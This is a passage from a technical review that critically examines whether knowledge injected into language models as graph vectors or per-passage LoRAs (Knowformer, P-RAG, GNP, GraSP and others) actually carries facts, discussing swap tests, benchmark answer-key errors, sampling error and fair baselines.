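Zhang and colleagues argue that training aligns Knowformer's graph vectors with the knowledge already in the model's weights. To support this, they trained FLAN-T5 XL on RiddleSense for five epochs, or passes through the data. After epochs 1, 3 and 5, they used t-SNE, a method for drawing long vectors as points on a plane, to plot the vectors injected into the last layer alongside that layer's feed-forward weights. The injected vectors gradually became more mixed with the weights. At the end of training, they were more mixed in deeper layers than in shallower ones.

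### What a t-SNE plot preserves

t-SNE starts from the distances between the original vectors. For each vector i, it gives every other vector j a probability of being its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all the vectors except i. The program sets σᵢ so that every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours, then places the points on the plane to match these probabilities as closely as possible. Close neighbours tend to stay close, but the size of a group and its distance from other groups mean little.

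The plots therefore suggest at most that the injected vectors ended up close to ordinary weights, which could happen without their carrying any facts. If a program injected a random row of the layer's own matrix for every riddle, that row would match the existing weights perfectly but contain no information about the riddle. Any training would also probably move the injected values, because the value projector starts at zero and they all start from the same point. And a fact that the model lacks might well need a vector unlike the existing weights.

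A more informative test would compute the key and value from another riddle's subgraph, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

### A test on news the models had not seen

The most direct study of injection used text passages, not graphs. *The Role of Parametric Injection* (Tang, Wu and Han, 2025; revised 2026) examined whether the LoRAs that P-RAG trains for each passage store facts or mainly make the model better at answering questions.

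To rule out facts the models already knew, the test used 300 news articles from 2025, published after the models' training data ended. A larger model wrote the questions, some about a single fact and others combining several. For each question, the test models received the LoRAs for the relevant article, the article's text, both or neither. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5 7B.

| What the model has | Score |
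|---|---|
| Question only | 15.83 |
| LoRAs | 20.33 |
| Text in the prompt | 69.83 |
| Text and LoRAs | 77.16 |

The LoRAs alone add 4.5 points and the text adds 54, so injection provides about a twelfth of the benefit of text. The LoRAs do convey some facts. When asked what a singer had fractured in an accident, one model answered the ankle without the LoRA and the nose, which is correct, with it.

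### Why F1 had favoured injection

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which introduced P-RAG, reported much better results for injection than for text. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the paper's use of F1, which measures word overlap.

Training on questions with short answers teaches the model to give short answers, which can raise its F1 score even when the answers are wrong. For example, if the right answer is "University of Chicago", the wrong answer "University of Washington" has an F1 score of 0.67 because it shares two of its three words. The sentence "She studied law at University of Chicago before she moved to Boston" contains the right answer, but its F1 score is 0.40 because only three of its 12 words match.

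Tang and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. They also removed the example questions from P-RAG's training and test prompts, because a LoRA could learn the format from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four question sets from the original work.

| Model | Question only | LoRAs | Text | Text and LoRAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
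| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 24.4 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2 | 32.8 | 30.0 | 36.0 |

Text now beats injection with the two smaller models but not with the largest, Qwen2.5 7B. The exception is due to ComplexWebQuestions, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.66% with LoRAs, 26.00% with text and 33.66% with neither. On the other three datasets, text beat LoRAs by about 2.4 points on average. The passages came from a keyword search, so the text may often have been a distraction on ComplexWebQuestions.

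### How much the LoRAs differ

If a LoRA stores what is specific to its passage, LoRAs for two passages from the same article should be more alike than LoRAs for unrelated passages. Tang and colleagues found that they were, but only slightly. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, even LoRAs for unrelated passages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65. They conclude that the LoRAs capture only part of each passage.

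The 0.65 is hard to interpret, since Yang and colleagues found that separately trained LoRAs were almost at right angles. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues compared the LoRA matrices themselves. A LoRA's A matrix starts with random values, and P-RAG trains it only briefly. If all the LoRAs started with the same values, they would stay similar whatever they learned. Comparing the products BA, which are added to the model's weights, would largely avoid this problem.

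Tang and colleagues excluded DyP-RAG, which generates its LoRAs with a hypernetwork, from their later tests because its LoRAs seemed to contain little document-specific information. This fits the high similarity of SHINE's updates. Yang and colleagues also found that hypernetwork LoRAs concentrate their effect in fewer directions than trained LoRAs do.

### The parametric knowledge score

To look inside the model, Tang and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward layer changes the predicted words. They took a token's vector x just before and just after the layer and converted each into word probabilities, as if it were the model's final output:

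q(x) = softmax( LayerNorm(x) · U )

where U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last vector into words. The layer's parametric knowledge score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

score = average of JSD( q(before), q(after) )

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

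JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log(Q/M)

The score is zero when the probabilities before and after a layer are identical. If "piggybank" and "repository" each have a probability of 50% before the layer, and the layer raises "piggybank" to 90%, the score is about 0.10. It is the same if the layer raises "repository" to 90% instead, because the score measures the size of a change and not whether the change is right.

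In all three models, injection clearly raised the score in the last few layers, but its effect in the early layers was inconsistent. Earlier research links deep layers to processing "high-level" knowledge, such as how events relate to one another, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the LoRAs store this kind of knowledge. This argument has the same weakness as the claim that KnowLA activates stored knowledge.

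Shorter answers could also raise the score. In the example about the accident, the model wrote a full sentence without the LoRA and only two words with it. A late layer may change the prediction very little on easy words such as "in" and "an", so a full sentence, which contains more of them, would have a lower average. Scoring both versions of the model on the same answer would remove this difference. A LoRA trained on general questions would also be a useful comparison, since it might raise the score in the same layers.

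### A LoRA that only teaches question answering

Tang and colleagues did use such a LoRA as a control in their accuracy tests. They trained it on passages and questions from two multi-hop question sets, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. They tested the models on 300 questions from each set and supplied the right passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and question set | Text | Text and general LoRA | Text and passage LoRAs |
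|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2Wiki | 39.33 | 45.66 | 46.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HotpotQA | 63.66 | 63.66 | 69.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2Wiki | 28.33 | 47.33 | 40.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.66 | 63.00 | 67.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2Wiki | 56.99 | 54.33 | 64.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 67.33 | 73.00 | 80.66 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to knowledge of the documents, because models with text and the general LoRA score below those with text and passage LoRAs. But with Qwen2.5 1.5B on 2Wiki, the general LoRA scores 7.3 points higher than the passage LoRAs, and with Llama on the same set, the two are only one question apart. Across the six rows, the passage LoRAs add an average of 9.6 points to text alone, only 3.3 more than the general LoRA adds. So about two thirds of the average gain could come from practice at answering questions.

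The same is true of injection without text. The general LoRA raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 14.00% to 24.66% on 2Wiki, while the LoRAs for the right passages raised it only to 18.33%. But with the 7B model on HotpotQA, the general LoRA made no difference and the passage LoRAs added 12 points, so some of the passage LoRAs' benefit seems to come from the passages.

P-RAG's training sequences put each question after its passage, so each LoRA is trained to answer with the relevant text in the context. The model has to do the same when it receives both the passage and its LoRA.

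### Irrelevant passages and other tasks

Tang and colleagues also replaced one or all of the three retrieved passages with random ones, which they used both as text and to train the LoRAs. Replacing all three amounts to a swap test. In that case, the LoRAs alone did no better than the plain model, so their usual advantage must come from the retrieved passages.

Text and LoRAs together still beat text alone. Every passage was irrelevant, so that advantage can't come from useful facts in the LoRAs. The LoRAs may help the model ignore irrelevant text, or they may just improve how it answers.

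Adding irrelevant LoRAs never lowered the model's score below what it achieved without documents, which Tang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model can recognise and ignore them. In Canedo's experiment, adding irrelevant triples to the prompt, in the form of a subgraph from another question, lowered F1 by 0.068 compared with no subgraph, though two of the six models were unaffected. Random passages are an easy test, however, and a LoRA trained on a closely related but wrong passage might do more damage.

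The benefits also carried over to checking claims and filling in an entity's missing property, even though the LoRAs were trained on questions. On both tasks, text and LoRAs together did best, and LoRAs alone generally did worse than text alone. That gap was largest for missing properties, where the model has to reproduce exact names. Both tasks need short answers, so they are not very different from the training questions. Tang and colleagues also scored the missing-property task with F1, the measure they had criticised.

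They recommend using text and LoRAs together, which gives up the shorter prompt that was one of the main reasons for injection. They also note that with current software, loading different LoRAs for each request can take longer than processing the extra text.

### When injected and remembered facts conflict

Tang and colleagues tested whether injection can override what a model remembers, using 900 questions with passages in which the key names had been replaced with false ones. The models gave the false answer more often with the LoRAs than without documents, more often still with the passages as text, and most often with both. Tang and colleagues call this greater faithfulness to the context, but it also means that a model is more likely to repeat a false fact it receives in both forms.

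In that test, the text and the LoRAs always agreed. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made them conflict in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*. They chose 3,268 facts that Qwen3 8B answered correctly, expressed them as triples, and made two false versions of each. They put one version in the prompt as text and used the SHINE hypernetwork to turn the other into a LoRA.

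| Answer follows | Share of cases (%) | Model's original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 57.10 | 0.842 |
| LoRA | 27.20 | 0.885 |
| The model's own memory | 8.75 | 0.962 |
| None of these | 6.95 | 0.894 |

The last column is the average probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer before it received any false facts. The model kept its own answer mostly when this probability had been very high. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar result from Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that generated LoRAs can fail to replace a fact the model holds strongly, and that selectively strengthening the LoRA helps.

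Zheng and colleagues swapped the two statements and reran the test, in case the false statement in the prompt had been more believable. Where the model had followed the prompt the first time, it did so again in 70.69% of cases, even though the prompt now contained the other statement. Where it had followed the LoRA, it did so again in only 46.34% of cases, and in 40.27% it stayed with the same statement, which was now in the prompt.

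They also split the LoRA's change to the vector at the last prompt token into a part along the original vector and a part at right angles to it. If the vector goes from (2, 0) to (3, 1), for example, the two parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They then added each part separately to a run without the LoRA. The part at right angles made the LoRA's answer much more likely, especially in the middle-to-late layers, while the other part did little. This experiment is better evidence for the role of later layers than the parametric knowledge score, because it tests the effect on a particular answer.

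Averaging the orthogonal changes over 1,000 examples gave one vector for the LoRA and one for the prompt. Adding either vector to the model's internal state in 100 new cases shifted its answers towards that source. Each vector averages over many different facts, so it probably represents which source to follow more than any one fact.

Facts from different sources are also hard to combine. When Zheng and colleagues split the facts needed to answer a multi-hop question across the model's memory, the prompt and the LoRA, the model did not reliably connect them. The main difficulty was connecting the fact in the LoRA with the others.

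### What should carry over to graph vectors

Injecting graphs probably loses detail too, because P-RAG uses more than a million numbers for a single passage and still misses most of the facts, while Knowformer's encoder has to fit a whole subgraph into 200 numbers. The effect of practice should also carry over to graphs, since Knowformer trains a LoRA as well.

The findings about late layers are less useful here because Knowformer injects only into the layers nearest the output, so its direct effects must appear there whatever the injected vectors contain.

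Adding LoRAs to text helps, but whether adding graph vectors would help in the same way is much less clear. P-RAG trains each LoRA on one passage, so the LoRA has to learn something from it. A graph encoder trained with the same facts in the prompt can learn little, because the model can get those facts from the text, as in the token collapse that Di Francesco and colleagues found.

### Direct tests on graphs

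Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, tested this with a model that processes images and text. A simulated robot moves through two to seven rooms of a house, and a program records the rooms and objects in a graph. The model then answers questions about the route from this graph, with a blank image. It receives the graph as text, as one token per node, or as both. The table shows the effect, on 800 questions, of replacing a graph with one from another route.

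| Memory the model was trained with | What is replaced | Answers changed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph tokens | Graph | 83 | 2.12 |
| Text and graph tokens | Graph | 12 | 0.25 |
| Text and graph tokens | Text | 203 | 16.38 |

Running the same model twice changes 9 to 12 answers, so a model given the text shows no sign of using its graph tokens. A model given only the tokens does use them, since swapping the graph lowers accuracy by 6.5 points on questions about when the robot saw things or how many rooms it visited. On questions about the number of rooms alone, accuracy falls from 66.4% to 47.4%.

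Graph tokens still convey much less than text. On the same group of questions, text raises the score of a model without any memory by 30.1 points, and graph tokens raise it by 8.3. Garg and colleagues ran the swap on one training run with one reassignment of the graphs, so the exact figures may vary.

They also tested an older design, which adds an averaged graph vector at the input and lets the model attend to the nodes after its last layer. This brought no clear gain, even though a simple classifier could often tell from the encoder's node vectors which of two objects the robot had seen first. The classifier scored 0.807, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it scored higher, at 0.856, with vectors from an untrained encoder. As with G-Retriever's tokens, the fact that information can be recovered from the vectors is weak evidence that the language model uses it.

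*Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, in which the model must give the number of hops between two nodes, from one to five. G-Retriever scored 0% on all four graphs under strict scoring, partly because it never replied with just a number. When the first number in its output was taken as its answer, it scored between 20% and 46%, compared with 20% for guessing.

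S²GE orders the graph tokens by their distance from the two nodes. The paper that introduces it compares this ordering with the same tokens shuffled and with no graph tokens. The figures are percentages of correct answers from one training run.

| Graph | Ordered tokens | Shuffled tokens | No tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (computer science papers) | 34.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
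| GoodReads (books) | 76.6 | 34.2 | 9.8 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 52.0 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

On the biomedical graph, the model scores 57.8%, but it scores almost the same without the graph, so this result doesn't show that the graph helps. A classifier could still use the tokens for this graph to identify which nodes were directly linked, with about 81% accuracy. On GoodReads, the tokens clearly matter, but two of the scores without tokens are well below chance, so removing the tokens may also disrupt the model's output. Shuffled tokens still come from the right graph, so shuffling can't replace a swap test. The ordering also gives the model information about distances, which makes the task easier than finding a path on its own.

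Neither study tested vectors injected into feed-forward layers.

### What an operator can no longer read

When triples are in the prompt, the people who run a system can read what the model received. If the model answers "repository" to the riddle, they can find the path through "robber" and remove it. Canedo cites an experiment in which misleading triples cut the F1 score of one graph-based system from 70% to 38%.

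With Knowformer, an operator can save the retrieved subgraph and each edge's score, but the language model receives only vectors that mix all the edges together. An edge's score therefore doesn't show whether that edge influenced the model. Ex-GraphRAG's node-by-node audit likewise covers the encoder but not the language model.

With a question-dependent method, the operator can remove one edge, recompute the vectors and see whether the answer changes. This requires another model run for each edge, and it can miss facts that the subgraph contains twice. With stored injection, there is no subgraph to inspect for each question. Removing a fact means training again, which can damage other facts, as happened in tests of InfuserKI. In their revised study, Tang and colleagues rate the interpretability of parametric injection as low.

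In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) tried to explain a fine-tuned model using the graph it was trained on. They trained a LoRA on a graph of bioinformatics tools, then searched for small changes that would most alter the graph's meaning. However, they measured this by comparing the words in the text of the original and altered graphs rather than the model's answers. The method can therefore pick out edges that matter to the graph's description but have no effect on the model.

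## How large the gains are and whether they come from the graph

Zhang and colleagues tested Knowformer, with ConceptNet as the graph, on four sets of multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA, RiddleSense, ARC and PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical tasks. With the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 (XL), Knowformer averaged 80.96%, compared with 73.91% for GNP, the graph-token method of Tian and colleagues. About four fifths of this seven-point lead comes from PIQA.

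| Model and method | OpenBookQA | RiddleSense | ARC | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, LoRA, no graph | 80.40 | 72.94 | 71.33 | 63.76 | 72.11 |
| XL, full fine-tuning, no graph | 82.80 | 74.12 | 73.30 | 63.55 | 73.44 |
| XL, LoRA and GNP | 83.40 | 75.49 | 72.45 | 64.31 | 73.91 |
| XL, LoRA and Knowformer | 85.00 | 78.43 | 73.38 | 87.03 | 80.96 |
| XXL, LoRA, no graph | 88.60 | 74.90 | 78.54 | 65.61 | 76.91 |
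| XXL, full fine-tuning, no graph | 89.40 | 80.78 | 76.82 | 65.61 | 78.15 |
| XXL, LoRA and GNP | 89.60 | 76.67 | 78.71 | 65.94 | 77.73 |
| XXL, LoRA and Knowformer | 90.00 | 80.98 | 79.78 | 90.08 | 85.21 |

On the other three sets, Knowformer beats GNP by an average of 1.8 points with the smaller model and 1.9 with the larger one. It beats full fine-tuning without a graph by 2.2 and 1.3 points, respectively.

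### The PIQA result

With the smaller model, Knowformer makes 64% fewer errors than LoRA alone on PIQA, but only 20% fewer on RiddleSense and 7% fewer on ARC. Zhang and colleagues call the PIQA result a breakthrough and credit their method, but they don't explain why a graph of everyday concepts should help so much more with physical tasks. Their ablations cover only RiddleSense and ARC, so they report no PIQA score for their own system without the graph.

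Zhang and colleagues presumably copied the PIQA baselines from Tian and colleagues, who had already published identical scores for all but one of the baselines in the FLAN-T5 comparison. The two groups may also have used different PIQA questions. Tian and colleagues' scores all fit a test set of 919 questions, but Knowformer's do not. With 919 questions, 800 right answers would give 87.05% and 799 would give 86.94%, and neither matches the reported 87.03%.

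The baselines also look too low. PIQA has two options per question, so guessing would score 50%. Full fine-tuning raised the larger model's score from 56.58% to only 65.61% on PIQA, but from 61.37% to 80.78% on RiddleSense. Something in Tian and colleagues' set-up, such as cutting off long answer options, may have held down every PIQA score. Information about the right answers may also have leaked into Knowformer's input. The obvious check would be to run Knowformer's code on PIQA without the graph. If it still scored close to 87%, the graph could not be the reason for the high score.

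The ablations on RiddleSense and ARC may have a similar problem. The four test scores for the version without injection match Tian and colleagues' LoRA scores to the second decimal. One of them, 78.54% on ARC, is possible with a test set of 1,165 questions but not with 1,172, which appears to be the number behind Knowformer's two main ARC scores. Tian and colleagues' other ARC scores also fit 1,165. If Zhang and colleagues copied these four scores too, the 5.5-point gain over LoRA on RiddleSense is partly due to differences between the two groups' training code.

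### Sampling error

If a model has a true accuracy of p, its score on n questions has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of Knowformer's 78.43% accuracy on 510 riddles is √(0.784 × 0.216 / 510), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 75% to 82%, which includes GNP's 75.49%.

With the smaller model, Knowformer beats GNP by 15 questions on RiddleSense, 8 on OpenBookQA and about 11 on ARC. Each gap could easily be due to chance, but together they come to 34 questions out of about 2,180. If exactly one method were right on 12% of the questions, the standard error of the total would be about 16 questions, and the lead would be roughly twice that. Knowformer's lead with the larger model is about the same size. A small real advantage therefore seems likely, although this calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Zhang and colleagues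 report no repeated runs.

### Triples in an untrained model's prompt

Zhang and colleagues' table also seems to show that graph facts do harm when the model receives them as text. The evidence comes from results for KAPING, a 2023 method that selects triples near the question's entities and adds them to the prompt. The table below gives Tian and colleagues' results with a frozen model, including those for their own method and for prompt tuning, which trains soft tokens without a graph. The PubMedQA results use UMLS, a medical graph, instead of ConceptNet.

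| Frozen model and test | Question only | KAPING, one hop | KAPING, two hops | Prompt tuning | GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, OpenBookQA | 69.20 | 60.00 | 58.80 | 72.20 | 79.80 |
| XL, RiddleSense | 53.73 | 41.37 | 40.78 | 53.33 | 66.86 |
| XL, PubMedQA | 71.50 | 70.00 | 70.00 | 72.00 | 76.75 |
| XXL, OpenBookQA | 76.80 | 60.00 | 60.60 | 78.80 | 87.20 |
| XXL, RiddleSense | 61.37 | 47.65 | 48.43 | 61.37 | 70.98 |
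| XXL, PubMedQA | 71.75 | 69.25 | 68.75 | 70.00 | 76.75 |

KAPING lowers accuracy by 9 to 17 points on OpenBookQA and RiddleSense. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant facts. But the model was not trained to use the list of triples KAPING supplies, whereas GNP trained its graph encoder on questions from each test for 50 epochs. Comparing the two methods therefore mixes the effects of format and training.

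Whether the language model is trained seems to matter more. With a frozen model, GNP beats prompt tuning by an average of 8.4 points across six datasets with the smaller FLAN-T5 and 9.3 points with the larger one. When the language model also has a LoRA, adding GNP raises the average by only 1.2 and 1.4 points, respectively. The difference is clearest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With the smaller model frozen, prompt tuning scores 66.67% and GNP scores 89.43%. LoRA alone scores 92.68%, and adding GNP doesn't change that score. So on this test, a LoRA can learn most of what GNP adds to the frozen model without needing a graph.

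### Holding the training equal

Zhang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model to read the graph as text. A fair comparison of text and injection would use the same language model, retrieved subgraph, training questions and scoring for both, with a similar number of trained weights and equal effort spent on tuning. A further version of the model would receive vectors of the same size from the wrong graph, to separate the benefit of the facts from that of the extra weights.

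In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) come closer to this. They trained four versions of Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) on artificial graphs of 20 to 100 nodes, using the same worked solutions, which showed each step of a search through the graph. One version had a LoRA and read the graph as text. Another read the same text with trained soft tokens that were the same for every graph. The other two used graph tokens, one with the edges also described in the text and one without. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first on graphs of the training size and then on graphs of 140 to 160 nodes. "Neighbours" means counting the nodes one step away, and "path" means deciding by depth-first search whether one node can be reached from another.

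| Method | Neighbours, same size | Neighbours, larger | Path, same size | Path, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, graph as text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Constant soft tokens, graph as text | 99.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Graph tokens, no edges in text | 76.2 | 15.8 | 95.8 | 25.4 |
| Graph tokens, graph as text | 99.2 | 87.4 | 97.8 | 85.2 |

The second and fourth methods are the most useful to compare, because both keep the language model frozen and give it the whole graph as text. On larger graphs, the model does worse with tokens computed from the graph than with constant tokens. This is partly because the encoder was designed with a fixed number of node positions, and those after the first 100 never had edges during training.

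The result differs for finding the shortest path, which none of the models had trained on. Graph tokens with text scored 39.8%, compared with 19.2% for LoRA and 6.0% for constant tokens. After 30 examples, however, LoRA reached 72.0%, while graph tokens with text fell slightly to 36.4%.

These graphs have no named relations, and their nodes are random words, so the tests measure how well a model follows links, not whether it can use facts. The closest comparison so far for knowledge graphs is between GRAFF and a LoRA that read the same graphs as text. GRAFF scored 1.1 to 4.9 points higher on ordinary test sets, a much smaller gap than the one between GNP and KAPING.

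### Random facts and noise

Even if graph representations beat text in a fair comparison, that would not show that the right facts caused the gain. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with five older systems that add graph facts to BERT-family models. They trained and tested each system with facts matched to the text, then again with facts drawn at random. For some systems they also tried Gaussian noise (vectors of random numbers). Across 12 datasets, the matched facts were no better overall than the random ones.

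The table gives F1 scores for three of the systems, averaged over five training runs. The scores without injection come from earlier papers.

| System and task | No injection | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, naming the type of an entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

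All three systems beat the plain model, so comparing only the first two columns would suggest that the facts had helped. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models can't untangle a graph with millions of entities and treat whatever they receive as noise. Noise can still help during training by making the examples more varied, as slightly altered photographs do for an image classifier. The gain over the plain model may also have other causes. ERNIE, for example, had extra pre-training with a knowledge graph, which the random facts did not undo.

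Fu and colleagues' remedy is a much simpler graph that keeps only each entity's title, type and general concept, taken from Wikidata and the dictionary database WordNet. They report that the systems then benefit from the right facts, as originally intended. If so, the earlier failure came at least partly from what the systems injected rather than from injection itself.

The random facts were present during training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to do equally well without the right facts, which a swap test can't show. The constant-token control for G-Retriever had the same outcome. The tasks limit this result, because a model can often find a medical term or the answer in a passage without outside knowledge. Questions that can't be answered from the text would be a harder test.

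### Counting connections

A graph can also help in a much simpler way than system designers intend. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the GNNs in systems that use a knowledge graph to answer multiple-choice questions. A very simple "graph neural counter" did better than all the existing GNN modules on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and they concluded that those modules may do little more than count.

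Counting edges can work because retrieval looks for paths between the question and every option. Suppose the program finds five edges linking "piggybank" to words in the question and only two for "repository". Counting would pick "piggybank", whatever the edges mean. The answer would still come from the graph, but from the density of its links rather than from any chain of facts.

Knowformer only narrowly beats this method. On OpenBookQA, Zhang and colleagues scored 71.00% with a version of their system that used RoBERTa-large, and they list the counter at 70.33%, a difference of about three questions out of 500. Fine-tuning without a graph scored 64.80%, so the counter achieves about nine tenths of Knowformer's gain there. Counting would also explain why Knowformer lost only about two points in the noise test, when distractors replaced half the nodes, since the right option still gets the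 highest count as long as enough links to it survive.

### CLEGR: graphs that a model cannot remember

Another drawback of test questions about real facts is that a model may be able to answer them without the graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with CLEGR, a benchmark of 1,000 invented underground railways. Half the graphs come with questions about single facts, such as what music plays at a station, and the other half with questions that require reasoning, such as finding the shortest route that uses only air-conditioned lines.

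One study compared three graph-token methods (TEA-GLM, GraphToken and G-Retriever) with a model that had ordinary trained soft tokens and no graph encoder. Every model also received the graph as text. All the models did very well on the factual questions. On the reasoning questions, the encoders of TEA-GLM and GraphToken brought almost no benefit, and G-Retriever did worse than the model without an encoder. Making the graphs about three times larger hurt models with and without encoders equally. The encoders also gave no advantage when models trained on railways were tested on computer networks.

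Petkar and colleagues trained each model for a single pass through the data, which may not be enough to train a new graph encoder. They also pooled each graph before giving it to the language model, so the result doesn't cover methods such as GRAFF that keep a separate vector for each node. Because the text already contained the whole graph, the encoder could only help by making the structure easier to use.

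In a second experiment, the models classified nodes from the text attached to them. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama 3 8B, with GraphToken as the graph-token method, and for GraphSAGE, a GNN that works without a language model.

| Network | Soft tokens, no graph | GraphToken | GraphSAGE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| History (books) | 84.99 | 85.91 | 83.24 |
| Arxiv (papers) | 76.03 | 75.49 | 73.00 |
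| Photo (products) | 74.90 | 76.61 | 96.54 |
| Cora (papers) | 28.69 | 86.72 | 87.31 |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 18.21 | 53.23 | 72.26 |

On Cora and CiteSeer, the graph tokens clearly carry useful information, but the GNN alone does as well as the full system or better, so the language model adds nothing. Petkar and colleagues confirmed this with a simple linear classifier on the graph tokens, which was nearly as accurate as the full system. On History and Arxiv, the text alone is enough, so none of these networks is a good test of whether a model can combine graph and text information.

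### Errors in the answer keys

Multiple-choice tests have a clear right answer, but they make it easy to use shortcuts such as counting. The most common alternatives are WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), whose open questions have answers in Freebase. About 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 used one or both to evaluate systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph.

Many of the answers in knowledge-graph question-answering datasets are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand. They judged 52% of the WebQSP sample and 49.33% of the CWQ sample to be correct, and 57% on average across the datasets. The WebQSP sample had only 100 questions, so the figure for the whole dataset could be from about 42% to 62%.

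Some WebQSP questions have wrong or outdated listed answers. The answer given for where Andy Murray started playing tennis is 2005, and the answer for who is president of Peru now is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Other questions, such as what to do in Atlanta today with kids, have no factual answer.

This makes it odd that some systems score above 90% on WebQSP. One likely reason is that these systems read the same graph the answers came from. If Freebase lists Humala as president, a system that retrieves this fact is marked correct, while a language model that names the current president is marked wrong. Part of the apparent gain from the graph may therefore come from reproducing its errors. The scoring rules also raise scores, since a system usually needs to match only one of the listed answers.

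Exact matching also favours systems that read the graph. For a question about what the Australian dollar is called, the listed answer in WebQSP is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" would be marked wrong. A model that reads the name in the graph can copy it, but a model answering from memory has to guess the wording. F1 can distort results in a similar way, as it did in the early comparisons of text with document LoRAs.

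### The value of the right facts as text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a replacement test, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 explores part of the graph and writes a question that needs at least two hops, along with a database query for the answer. The program keeps the question only if the query returns GPT-4.1's answer. In a manual check of 300 of the 10,787 questions, 96.3% were correct.

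The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with exact matching and then with a second language model accepting answers that mean the same as the correct one. Plan-on-Graph is the best retrieval system tested. The "right facts" are the few triples that support the answer, given as text.

| System | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question only | 6.88 | 12.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, right facts | 69.79 | 73.79 |
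| GPT-4o, question only | 45.29 | 54.21 |
| GPT-4o with Plan-on-Graph | 50.67 | 60.18 |
| GPT-4o, right facts | 82.46 | 84.89 |

When answers are judged by meaning, putting the right facts in the prompt raises GPT-4o's score by 31 points, while retrieval with Plan-on-Graph raises it by only 6. With exact matching, the right facts appear to add 37 points, so about six of those points come from getting the name right. Llama 2 with the right facts easily beats GPT-4o without them. All these gains come from text in the prompt, and they are far larger than any reliable gain from Knowformer, so finding the right facts seems to matter more than how the model receives them. However, the prompts contained hardly anything besides the right facts, which no real retriever can guarantee.

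The facts also help most where the model lacks them. FreeBaseQA, another of the audited sets, has an answer key that is almost free of errors, but GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions without any graph, which leaves little room for a graph to help.

### A GNN that passes on its answer as text

A GNN can also help a language model without giving it any vectors. *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes GLOW, a system that answers questions whose answers are missing from the graph. A GNN predicts likely answers, and the prompt lists them as words. The language model has no additional training.

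On the paper's own benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 30% on one-hop questions without the graph. It scored 60% with nearby triples in the prompt, 80% with the GNN's candidates, and 83% with both. On two-hop questions, it scored highest with triples alone, at 44%, compared with 42% with both, 37% with candidates alone, and 19% without the graph.

The one-hop gains show that a GNN can contribute something the triples lack. But Abdallah and colleagues trained a separate GNN for each type of question, such as which species a protein comes from, so each GNN learned from known answers of the same type, while the language model did not. A language model fine-tuned on those answers would be a fairer baseline.

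### GraSP: a small model selects and a large one answers

*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) presents GraSP, which uses two language models to combine soft tokens with a closed model.

The program first retrieves a two-hop subgraph by comparing the triples with the question. A two-layer GNN then computes a vector for each entity, and a projector turns these vectors into soft tokens for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. This model also receives the question and the entity names, and selects the relevant entities. In training, the correct selection is the set of entities on the shortest path to the known answer. GPT-5.2, a closed model, receives the selected entities and their relations as ordinary text and either answers the question or names an entity from which to search further.

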